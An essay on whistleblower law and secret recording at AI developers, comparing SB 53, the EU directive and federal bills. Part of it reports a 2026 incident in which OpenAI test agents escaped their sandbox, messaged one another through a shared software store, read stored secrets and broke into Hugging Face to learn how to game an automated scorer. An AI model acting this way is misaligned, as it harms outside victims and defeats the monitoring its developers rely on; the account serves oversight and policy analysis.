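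Suppose an AI company illegally fires a researcher who earns $300,000 a year, and discovers her secret recordings eight months later. She wins her case three years after the firing. Ignoring anything she earned elsewhere, she would normally receive $900,000 in back pay. If the company proves that it would have fired her for recording, she receives $200,000, her pay for the eight months before the discovery.

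### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Two federal rules help an employee pass information to the authorities. Neither gives her a right to record.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication. The SEC applies the rule to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023, it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards.

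OpenAI employees invoked this rule in a July 2024 complaint, alleging that the company's agreements required them to give up such rewards and to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson and colleagues reported that the complaint was still unresolved in June 2025. They also noted its argument that breaking public safety commitments could amount to misleading investors. This argument would not help employees of the least forthcoming developers, those that made no such commitments.

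The rule concerns communicating with the SEC and does not mention how people gather evidence. An employee could still argue that firing her over a recording she made for the SEC impedes her report, but a general ban on recording at work does not stop anyone from telling the SEC what they heard.

The second rule, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), concerns trade secrets. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal, which the public cannot read. An employee who sues for retaliation can share the secret with her lawyer and use it in the case if she files it under seal and otherwise follows the court's orders.

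This immunity has several gaps that matter for AI. It would not normally cover a recording sent to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, which is neither a government agency nor a lawyer, and it never covers a post on social media. The employee must also suspect a violation of law, and breaking a voluntary pledge may not be illegal. The immunity does not excuse other offences, such as recording people illegally or hacking into a computer.

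An employee may also have to fight a lawsuit before the immunity protects her. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents home and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset, because nobody had yet established what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report a violation.

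### Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive

Under Article 21 of the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, people who report in line with the directive are not liable for how they acquired or accessed the information, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". If it was, national criminal law applies.

According to the directive's introductory notes, the immunity should cover employees who copy documents or remove them from the premises in breach of their contracts, and even those who read a co-worker's emails or enter places they do not normally go. It does not cover crimes such as hacking and physical trespass. O'Day, who lost in the United States after searching his supervisor's desk, might therefore have had a better case under this directive if he had been reporting a breach of EU law.

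Whether Article 21 protects an employee who records secretly depends on the country. Secret recording is a crime in Germany, so the article would not normally protect an employee there from prosecution. Recording a conversation one takes part in is generally not a crime in Ireland, so an employee in Dublin would have a much stronger claim to immunity. Colleagues at the same company therefore have different protection for recording the same video call.

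The directive covers reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. To escape liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement, she also needs reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, so it would be risky to hand over a whole recording when a short part would be enough.

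### Three invented employees

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Clara work for an AI developer that bans secret recording. They work in New York, where people may record their own conversations, and each reasonably suspects that the company is misleading investors about safety.

| | Ruth | Omar | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | One launch meeting she was invited to | Every conversation he has at work for eight months | One security meeting she was invited to |
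| Recipient | The SEC | The SEC, which gets three hours out of 600 | Everyone, through social media |
| Reason | She expects an executive to tell staff to hide a failed test | He distrusts the management | She wants to prove that the company exaggerates its security |
| Unrelated or sensitive material | Very little | Salaries, research plans and colleagues' private lives | Details that could help someone steal model weights |
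| Chance that the law protects the recording | Fair | Poor | Very poor |

Ruth has the strongest case because she had a specific reason to record and gave the result only to an agency that could act on it. Rule 21F-17 would stop the company from using a confidentiality agreement to block her report, and the trade secret immunity should cover anything sensitive she disclosed in confidence. The company's best argument would be that she knowingly broke its recording ban when she could have taken notes. She could reply that the executive would deny giving the instruction. A body like the Labor Department's board might accept this, but the court that decided Spagnolia's case might not.

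The number of recordings alone would not defeat Omar's claim, since Mosbaugh made 277 tapes and won. The problem is that Omar recorded everything, including conversations unrelated to safety, much like the recording the board described in *Hoffman*. His report to the SEC could still be protected, so the company would have to show that it fired him for the recording rather than the report. If it learned about the other 597 hours only after firing him illegally, a court could still cut his back pay under *McKennon*.

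Omar's case also shows that the law favours selective recording, even though a complete set of recordings is more informative as evidence. A better compromise might be to record every meeting of the committee that approves launches, and nothing else. This would give investigators a complete record of one subject, and each recording would have a clear purpose.

Clara may well be right that the company's security is poor, but her post makes it worse, and she could have shown the recording to a regulator or a lawyer instead. The trade secret immunity does not cover her. Working in Europe would probably not protect her either, because the directive generally protects public disclosure only if an earlier report to the authorities got no adequate response, or in special circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public. Even then, she would struggle to explain why revealing the breach required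 publishing the details. If she had reported to the SEC before posting, that report would remain protected, but the post would give the company a strong separate reason to fire her.

All three would be worse off in San Francisco, where recording these meetings without everyone's consent would normally be a crime. The main law against retaliation for reporting to the SEC, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, protects a "lawful act" of providing information, and the company would argue that handing over an illegal recording does not qualify. Ruth could still write down what the executive said and send her notes to the SEC.

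## Other ways to check a developer's safety claims

Ruth's notes to the SEC are one alternative to a secret recording, but there are better ways to check many safety claims. Outsiders can question a company's staff in confidence, demand its records, or work inside the company as embedded evaluators with roughly the access an employee has.

| Method | What it can verify | Who controls access | How it fails | Whom it exposes |
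|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret recording | What people said and knew | The person recording | Misleading clips, and it is often illegal | The person recording and everyone in the room |
| Embedded evaluators | Test results, and whether staff follow the company's rules | The company, unless a law requires access | Narrow scope, redactions, fear of losing access | Staff who talk to them |
| Confidential staff interviews | Pressure, private doubts and unwritten habits | The interviewer, if staff can come forward without the company's help | Poor memory, grudges, too few volunteers | Interviewees from small teams |
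| Compulsory records | What emails, logs and minutes contain | A court, legislature or agency | Delay, missing files, officials who don't know what to request | Anyone whose messages are in the files |
| Compulsory incident reports | That something went wrong, and how the company responded | The company, within limits set by law | The company misses the incident or plays it down | Mainly the company |
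| Leaked documents | What someone wrote, and to whom | The leaker and the journalist | Missing context | The leaker and anyone the company wrongly suspects |
| An ordinary report to a regulator | Little by itself, but it can start an investigation | The employee, then the regulator | The regulator lacks the power or staff to follow it up | The employee |

Outsiders have used several of these methods since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No published account of the breach relies on a secret recording, so the case shows how much the other methods can reveal.

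### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, and an internal research model. The agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system without identifying the system's owner. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to suspect its own agents on 20 July, and it announced this on 21 July.

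OpenAI took much longer to publish the earlier warning signs. Its staff described some of them at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, and the technical report followed on 26 August.

| What happened | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents began leaving one another messages in a shared software store | 12–13 May | 5 August |
| An internal team saw an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | 26 August |
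| A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | 27 June | 26 August |
| OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | 20 July | 21 July |

OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Koch and his co-authors criticised it for disclosing the attack only after Hugging Face had. But according to OpenAI's own timeline, it did not know about the attack until then, so the delay would be a failure of monitoring rather than concealment. Their criticism is stronger for a separate incident involving a German-language wiki. They say OpenAI kept that incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman said of such delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

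OpenAI would probably have struggled to hide its role in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and found the address of OpenAI's software store among the evidence. When a model harms an outsider, the victim's records provide a check that the developer does not control, but nobody outside would have similar records of a skipped safety test.

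OpenAI also revised its account over the summer, for example by adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* sensibly argues that such changes are acceptable as long as the company dates and explains them.

### What outsiders found in six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and what they could not check.

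About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the researchers' finding that the agents could already produce the answers to the exercises and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They wanted to trick it into accepting answers they had obtained illegitimately. This finding corrected many press accounts, which had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the exercises. A recorder in an OpenAI meeting could not have revealed the agents' aim during the attack, because OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack at the time.

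The researchers got better access when they complained. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 agent transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could make the agents look more uniformly hostile than they were, just as the worst clip from 40 meetings would misrepresent a company. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. To check for gaps, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their data covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Someone with a few secret recordings has no comparable way to measure how much is missing.

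OpenAI still controlled the investigation. It set the dates the researchers could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR reported that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The last omission began to look serious in September, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had also broken into or probed American and Australian government websites, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

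METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admitted worrying that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. That worry affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return will always face some pressure of this kind.

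The researchers also had too much data to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that these agents had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. In one case, an agent's summary did not make clear that another agent had acted maliciously.

The researchers learned a little from interviews about events outside their assigned dates. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, several of whom said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. These interviews were not a good test of what staff would say in confidence, because OpenAI had arranged the visit and could presumably tell who had taken part. To learn about pressure from executives, an interviewer would need to let employees make contact privately, and to speak to enough of them that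 the company could not easily tell who said what.

METR has asked for outside experts to get more access after serious incidents, so that they can run the models involved and examine their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

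### Employees' emails and official demands

Some of the most damaging evidence about OpenAI's decisions came from ordinary emails. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article from 29 September, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the breach because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

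The emails are good evidence that executives received a warning and put the schedule first. They are better than a recording in some ways, since they are dated, name their recipients and have no inaudible passages. But the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, and readers have not seen the full exchange. OpenAI's technical report partly supports the employees' concern. The company concluded that the safeguards it uses on released models would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests.

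The two employees are exposed even though the article does not name them, because the executives know who emailed them. This would be true even if someone else had given the messages to the newspaper.

An official investigator could obtain the rest of the exchange. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. A developer can more easily refuse informal questions. Koch and his co-authors report that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked.

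Subpoenas can be slow, and investigators have to know what to ask for. An insider can tell them without handing over any documents. A tip to request the spring emails about monitoring might be as useful to the Alabama investigators as an hour of audio, and would carry far less legal risk.

Mandatory incident reports would not depend on a tip, but their value depends on what companies must report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, generally requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. As enacted, the definition covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and the breach at Hugging Face hurt nobody. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue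 about whether the breach qualified. Even if it did, OpenAI could not have reported the attack before noticing it.

An employee's ordinary report is most effective when the regulator has strong powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could demand generator data from the Vogtle plant, which could not restart without the commission's approval. No American agency has comparable powers over the release of an AI model.

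### Evaluators with an employee's access

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on every leading developer to give embedded evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access without waiting for competitors, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the access would be permanent.

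An outside tester can check a developer's security controls directly. Anthropic has already tried this on a small scale. Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside the company, pretending to be an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to run a rogue copy without anyone noticing.

Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Lau and colleagues noted that Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's essay but announced no similar commitments. Koch and his co-authors objected that Altman's promise meant little after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers.

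On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits the companies to:

- internal controls
- dedicated oversight teams
- independent external auditors
- an independent committee to review the findings.

The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but courts can't enforce a moral obligation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord might still be useful if it leads to something stricter, and the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A public promise to hire an auditor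 is also easier to check than a promise to be careful.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) went further by making embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. A legal requirement would apply to companies that do not volunteer, and could stop a developer from removing an evaluator who found something embarrassing. Amodei added that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

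One objection is that evaluators can only hold a company to the standards available to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practice Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an evaluator could truthfully certify that a developer had kept its promises even though its models were still dangerous. Others have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large developer could afford a resident team of evaluators more easily than a small competitor, though a law might exempt companies below a certain size.

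Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Carmen Segarra had that kind of access to Goldman Sachs, but her superiors overturned her finding, and the public heard the argument only because she had secretly recorded it. Embedded evaluators may therefore need protection from their own employer as well as from the developer, and a right to publish dissents. California took a small step towards making evaluators independent in September with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

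### What secret recording costs a safety team

A safety researcher who suspects that a colleague is recording may share an unproven worry only in private, or not at all. This harm can spread well beyond one meeting, because staff who learn of one secret recording will wonder whether there are others.

The best evidence on how recording affects candour comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. In 1993 most of its members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their past meetings. The Fed then agreed to publish transcripts after a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members voiced less disagreement afterwards. Hansen, McMahon and Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), compared newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, with experienced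 ones. After the change, the newer members conformed more but also seemed to prepare more thoroughly. The researchers' measure of who influenced the discussion suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

Hidden recorders at an AI developer would probably have a worse effect. The Fed's members knew that every meeting was recorded and that nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years, so they could prepare. An engineer who fears a hidden recorder doesn't know which of her remarks might appear online next week, and the easiest way to protect herself is to say less.

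*AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from openly recorded business meetings. Non-managers spoke nearly as much as managers, and women participated 9% more than men. Read AI, which sells a meeting assistant, ran the study with an outside expert. But people who talk more don't necessarily admit doubts, and they may talk more in recorded meetings because companies choose to record the less sensitive ones.

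Supporters of secret recording can reply that silence already does harm. The two OpenAI employees spoke candidly about monitoring, and executives told them about the release schedule. If many others have stopped raising concerns, secret recording would suppress less candour, and executives who fear being recorded might take warnings more seriously. This reply is persuasive for meetings in which executives overrule their safety staff, but much weaker for working meetings in which researchers compare half-formed worries. Colleagues who hear about a recorder also won't know which kind of meeting its owner chose to record.

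Recordings can also leak security details. Axios reported that during the tests, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials from its own security monitoring tool. Staff discussing how to respond would have had to talk about which systems were still vulnerable. A recording of that discussion on an employee's phone would be useful to an attacker, even if the employee only wanted to show that executives had ignored a warning.

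A company that finds a hidden recorder can't easily tell whether it belongs to a whistleblower or a spy. Both hide a device and move files out of the company's systems. The main difference may be who receives the files, and the company can learn that only after it is too late to stop the transfer. More than two months after OpenAI found a recorder in its conference room, the motive of the engineer charged with placing it is still in dispute. Each case like this gives developers a reason to search staff more closely and admit fewer people to important meetings, so honest insiders may see less.

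### Keeping official transcripts

Many companies now record their own meetings with AI notetakers, programs that join a call and transcribe it. Stoller describes notetakers that stayed on a call after some people had left, recorded the others' gossip and emailed it to the whole team. Some employers have responded by keeping only summaries or by letting the host stop the recording when the discussion becomes sensitive. Both are reasonable ways to deal with gossip, but they could also remove evidence that a safety investigator would need. For example, a summary might include the team's approval of a launch but omit an engineer's objection.

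A law could instead require AI developers to keep full transcripts of a few kinds of meeting, such as those that approve a release or decide whether to continue a test after an alarm. Everyone present would know about the recording, which would avoid most of the trouble with California's consent rule. Investigators would have a record of every such meeting rather than one person's selection. To make tampering detectable, the company could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each file on the same day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

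Aviation has a similar compromise. Pilots know that a cockpit recorder captures what they say, and American accident investigators can listen to the recording after a crash. Federal law bars the investigators from releasing the audio, though they publish the relevant parts of a transcript. The aviation regulator does not use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. An AI developer's transcripts could have similar limits, so that an investigator could read an engineer's doubts but her manager could not use them against her.

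Such a record would have been useful for 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has disclosed the decision but not the discussion behind it, and METR's researchers did not examine how OpenAI responded to the warnings. A transcript could show whether anyone argued for stopping and whether the release schedule came up. A secret recording could show the same only if someone on that call happened to be recording.

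Executives could still make decisions in private and announce them at the official meeting. The rule could discourage this by requiring a written reason for every release decision and a note of who paused a transcript and when. An employee who noticed that the important decisions always came during the pauses could then report this to a regulator without recording anyone.

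## What whistleblower rules for AI developers cover, and what could be added

If an employee tells a regulator about suspicious pauses in official transcripts, the whistleblower law that covers her determines whether her employer can fire her for it. The rules written for AI developers differ a good deal, and only the European ones expressly deal with how she obtained her evidence. The American rules and proposals protect what she tells the authorities and leave the treatment of any recording to the courts.

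| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Senate bill | Discussion draft |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
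| Does a danger that breaks no law count? | Yes, if it could be catastrophic | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Apparently not |
| Who has to prove why the company acted? | The employer, once the employee shows that her report contributed | The employer, once the employee shows that she reported and then suffered harm | Same as SB 53 | Not in the official summary |
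| Gathering or recording evidence | No mention | Immunity, unless the gathering was a crime in itself | No mention, but it protects "any lawful act" of providing information | No mention in the official summary |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 protects "covered employees" of companies that train the most powerful models. The law defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (FindLaw). A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would normally qualify. A contractor or an executive's assistant who takes the minutes at launch meetings probably would not, although both may hear just as much. Transformer noted that an earlier, vetoed bill had defined employees more broadly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility.

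A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
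- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

She may also report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, which is more useful for testing safety claims. These rules forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow their own published safety frameworks. A researcher who reports that such a developer skipped a test its framework required would therefore be reporting a breach of the law, whereas Carmen Segarra lost her case because the Federal Reserve letter she relied on was only advice.

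Employees outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (Justia, *2021 California Code*, 2021). It protects any employee who reports a breach of state or federal law, including SB 53, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

The main provision (also on FindLaw) lets a covered employee report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It does not include journalists or nonprofit evaluators. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and send those who do monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors must see these reports every quarter, except for anyone accused in the report.

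If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that her report probably contributed to its decision. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. While the case continues, a court can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The court must also consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting. But the company may discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim, and a developer would probably argue that this includes making a secret recording.

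*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a hypothetical example that shows how much the threshold matters. A company's own tests show that its new model can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public.

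They wrote this before SB 53 became law, when it was doubtful whether an employee who reported the results would have any protection. Even now, tens of millions of dollars is far below the $1 billion threshold, so she would have to argue that an attack on infrastructure could seriously hurt more than 50 people. She might do better to report that her employer had lied about following its framework, if the company is large enough for that rule to apply.

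### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. The European Commission launched a secure online tool for such reports in November 2025, according to Transformer.

The directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including former employees, job applicants and people who work for contractors or suppliers. An outside evaluator of a developer's models would probably qualify. The directive protects reports of breaches, not of every danger, but a breach includes conduct that obeys the letter of EU rules while defeating their purpose. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Concealing a serious danger would therefore often be a breach.

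The directive also puts more of the burden of proof on the employer than American law does. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its actions. Member states must make interim relief available while the case continues.

An engineer in San Francisco could send the Commission a report, but European law would probably not stop a Californian employer from firing her. SB 53 might not protect her either, because its list of recipients does not include foreign regulators.

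### Developers' own policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements, and updated it in January 2026. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the policy bans retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline. AIWI said that, as of January 2026, Anthropic had shared details of its policy and committed to publishing it.

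These policies are hard for an employee to enforce. AIWI's preliminary review found that OpenAI's protections against retaliation may be voluntary, and that the people who handle complaints are not clearly separate from the legal department and executives. Transformer pointed out that the same legal team would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants developers to publish statistics on how many people use their internal channels and what happens to the complaints. These figures would help outsiders judge a policy, although few complaints could mean either that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the channel.

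Most developers have published less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, scored them out of 10 on whether their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements leave staff free to report safety concerns. In the January 2026 results that AIWI cites, Anthropic scored 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. Companies scored 0 if they had disclosed no such protection, so some may have protections that outsiders can't see.

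The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic did support SB 53. A developer could reduce the risk to its trade secrets by telling staff which evidence they may save for a regulator and how to store it safely. Neither AIWI nor Transformer describes any developer doing so.

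### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

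The bill sets no minimum number of casualties, so the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would have a better case under it than under SB 53. However, her employer added some safeguards and could argue that this was an appropriate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words about the company's response because, they argue, the wording makes a whistleblower show both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate.

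This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the company failed to respond. But another drawback of the wording is that it could encourage secret recording. A company usually decides in meetings how to respond to a danger, so an employee who fears a dispute about the response has more reason to record those meetings.

The bill's rules on proof come from an aviation whistleblower law and work like those in SB 53. A whistleblower would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay and damages. Her employer could not use a contract to take these rights away.

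The phrase "any lawful act" could extend this protection to some recordings. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board has protected lawful, targeted recordings under nuclear and aviation law, and it would probably hear appeals under this bill too. But the bill protects lawful acts "in providing information", so a company could argue that recording a meeting is a separate, earlier act. The word "lawful" would still exclude most secret recordings in California.

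The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had tried a faster route on 24 June by proposing an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment's protections as nearly identical to the original bill's and thought it was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. However, the Congressional Record (2026) shows senators submitted more than 200 amendments to the defence bill that day. The Senate ordered Grassley's "to lie on the table", meaning senators could bring it up later but had not agreed to it.

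The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

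The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection for people who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention dangers that break no law. But the draft would also require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors, so an employee who reported a skipped test could be reporting a violation.

The draft could still weaken protection for some Californian whistleblowers. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not general laws. California's general whistleblower law would therefore remain in force, but a developer could argue that the draft overrides the whistleblower provisions in SB 53. If a court agreed, a researcher who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law would lose her protection under SB 53, and the draft apparently would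 not replace it.

None of these federal proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Six possible additions

Gitau and colleagues propose 12 amendments to the Senate bill, including protecting outside evaluators, banning retaliation through an employee's visa status, and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. None of the 12 deals with gathering or recording evidence. Existing laws and campaigners' proposals already contain versions of one of the six additions below, on reinstatement and proof. The other five are mainly inferences from the experience of informants and whistleblowers.

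That experience most strongly supports protecting informants' identities, giving whistleblowers faster remedies and requiring developers to keep safety records. It gives some support to protecting limited evidence gathering. The proposals on custody and on recording under an agency's direction rest more on judgement.

#### Protect lawful and limited evidence gathering

Congress could forbid employers to punish an employee for copying a document or recording a conversation if she met four conditions:

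- gathering the evidence was legal
- she had a specific reason to expect evidence of something the law lets her report
- she took no more than she reasonably needed
- she gave it only to a lawyer or a public agency.

Courts already weigh similar factors, but an employee often learns how they apply only after she has lost her job. The Labor Department's rulings on Allen Mosbaugh and Felipe Franchini suggest that such a rule can work in industries with serious safety risks. But these are only two cases, and nobody has measured whether such protection leads to better reports.

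Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. A thief caught with confidential files could also claim he was collecting them for the SEC. Congress could reduce these risks by excluding model weights, passwords and classified information from the law's protection, and by requiring the employee to deliver the evidence within a few days.

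Defining how much an employee needs would be harder. She rarely knows which facts investigators will want, so she will be tempted to take too much. Briefly talking to a lawyer before she copies anything might help more than a precise definition. In California, the rule would mainly protect people who copy documents, because most secret recordings would fail the first condition.

#### Allow recording under a public agency's direction

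Lawmakers could limit legal protection to secret recordings that a public agency had approved and directed an employee to make. An official would then have to decide whether the suspected violation was serious enough to justify recording and whether other evidence would be sufficient. The employee would also know that she was acting legally.

California's Attorney General may already be able to use secret recordings to test an AI developer's safety claims. The Attorney General enforces SB 53 and is one of the officers who may direct someone to record without every speaker's consent. No public record shows the office using this power for that purpose, and a court might hesitate to allow it because SB 53 punishes violations with civil penalties rather than prison.

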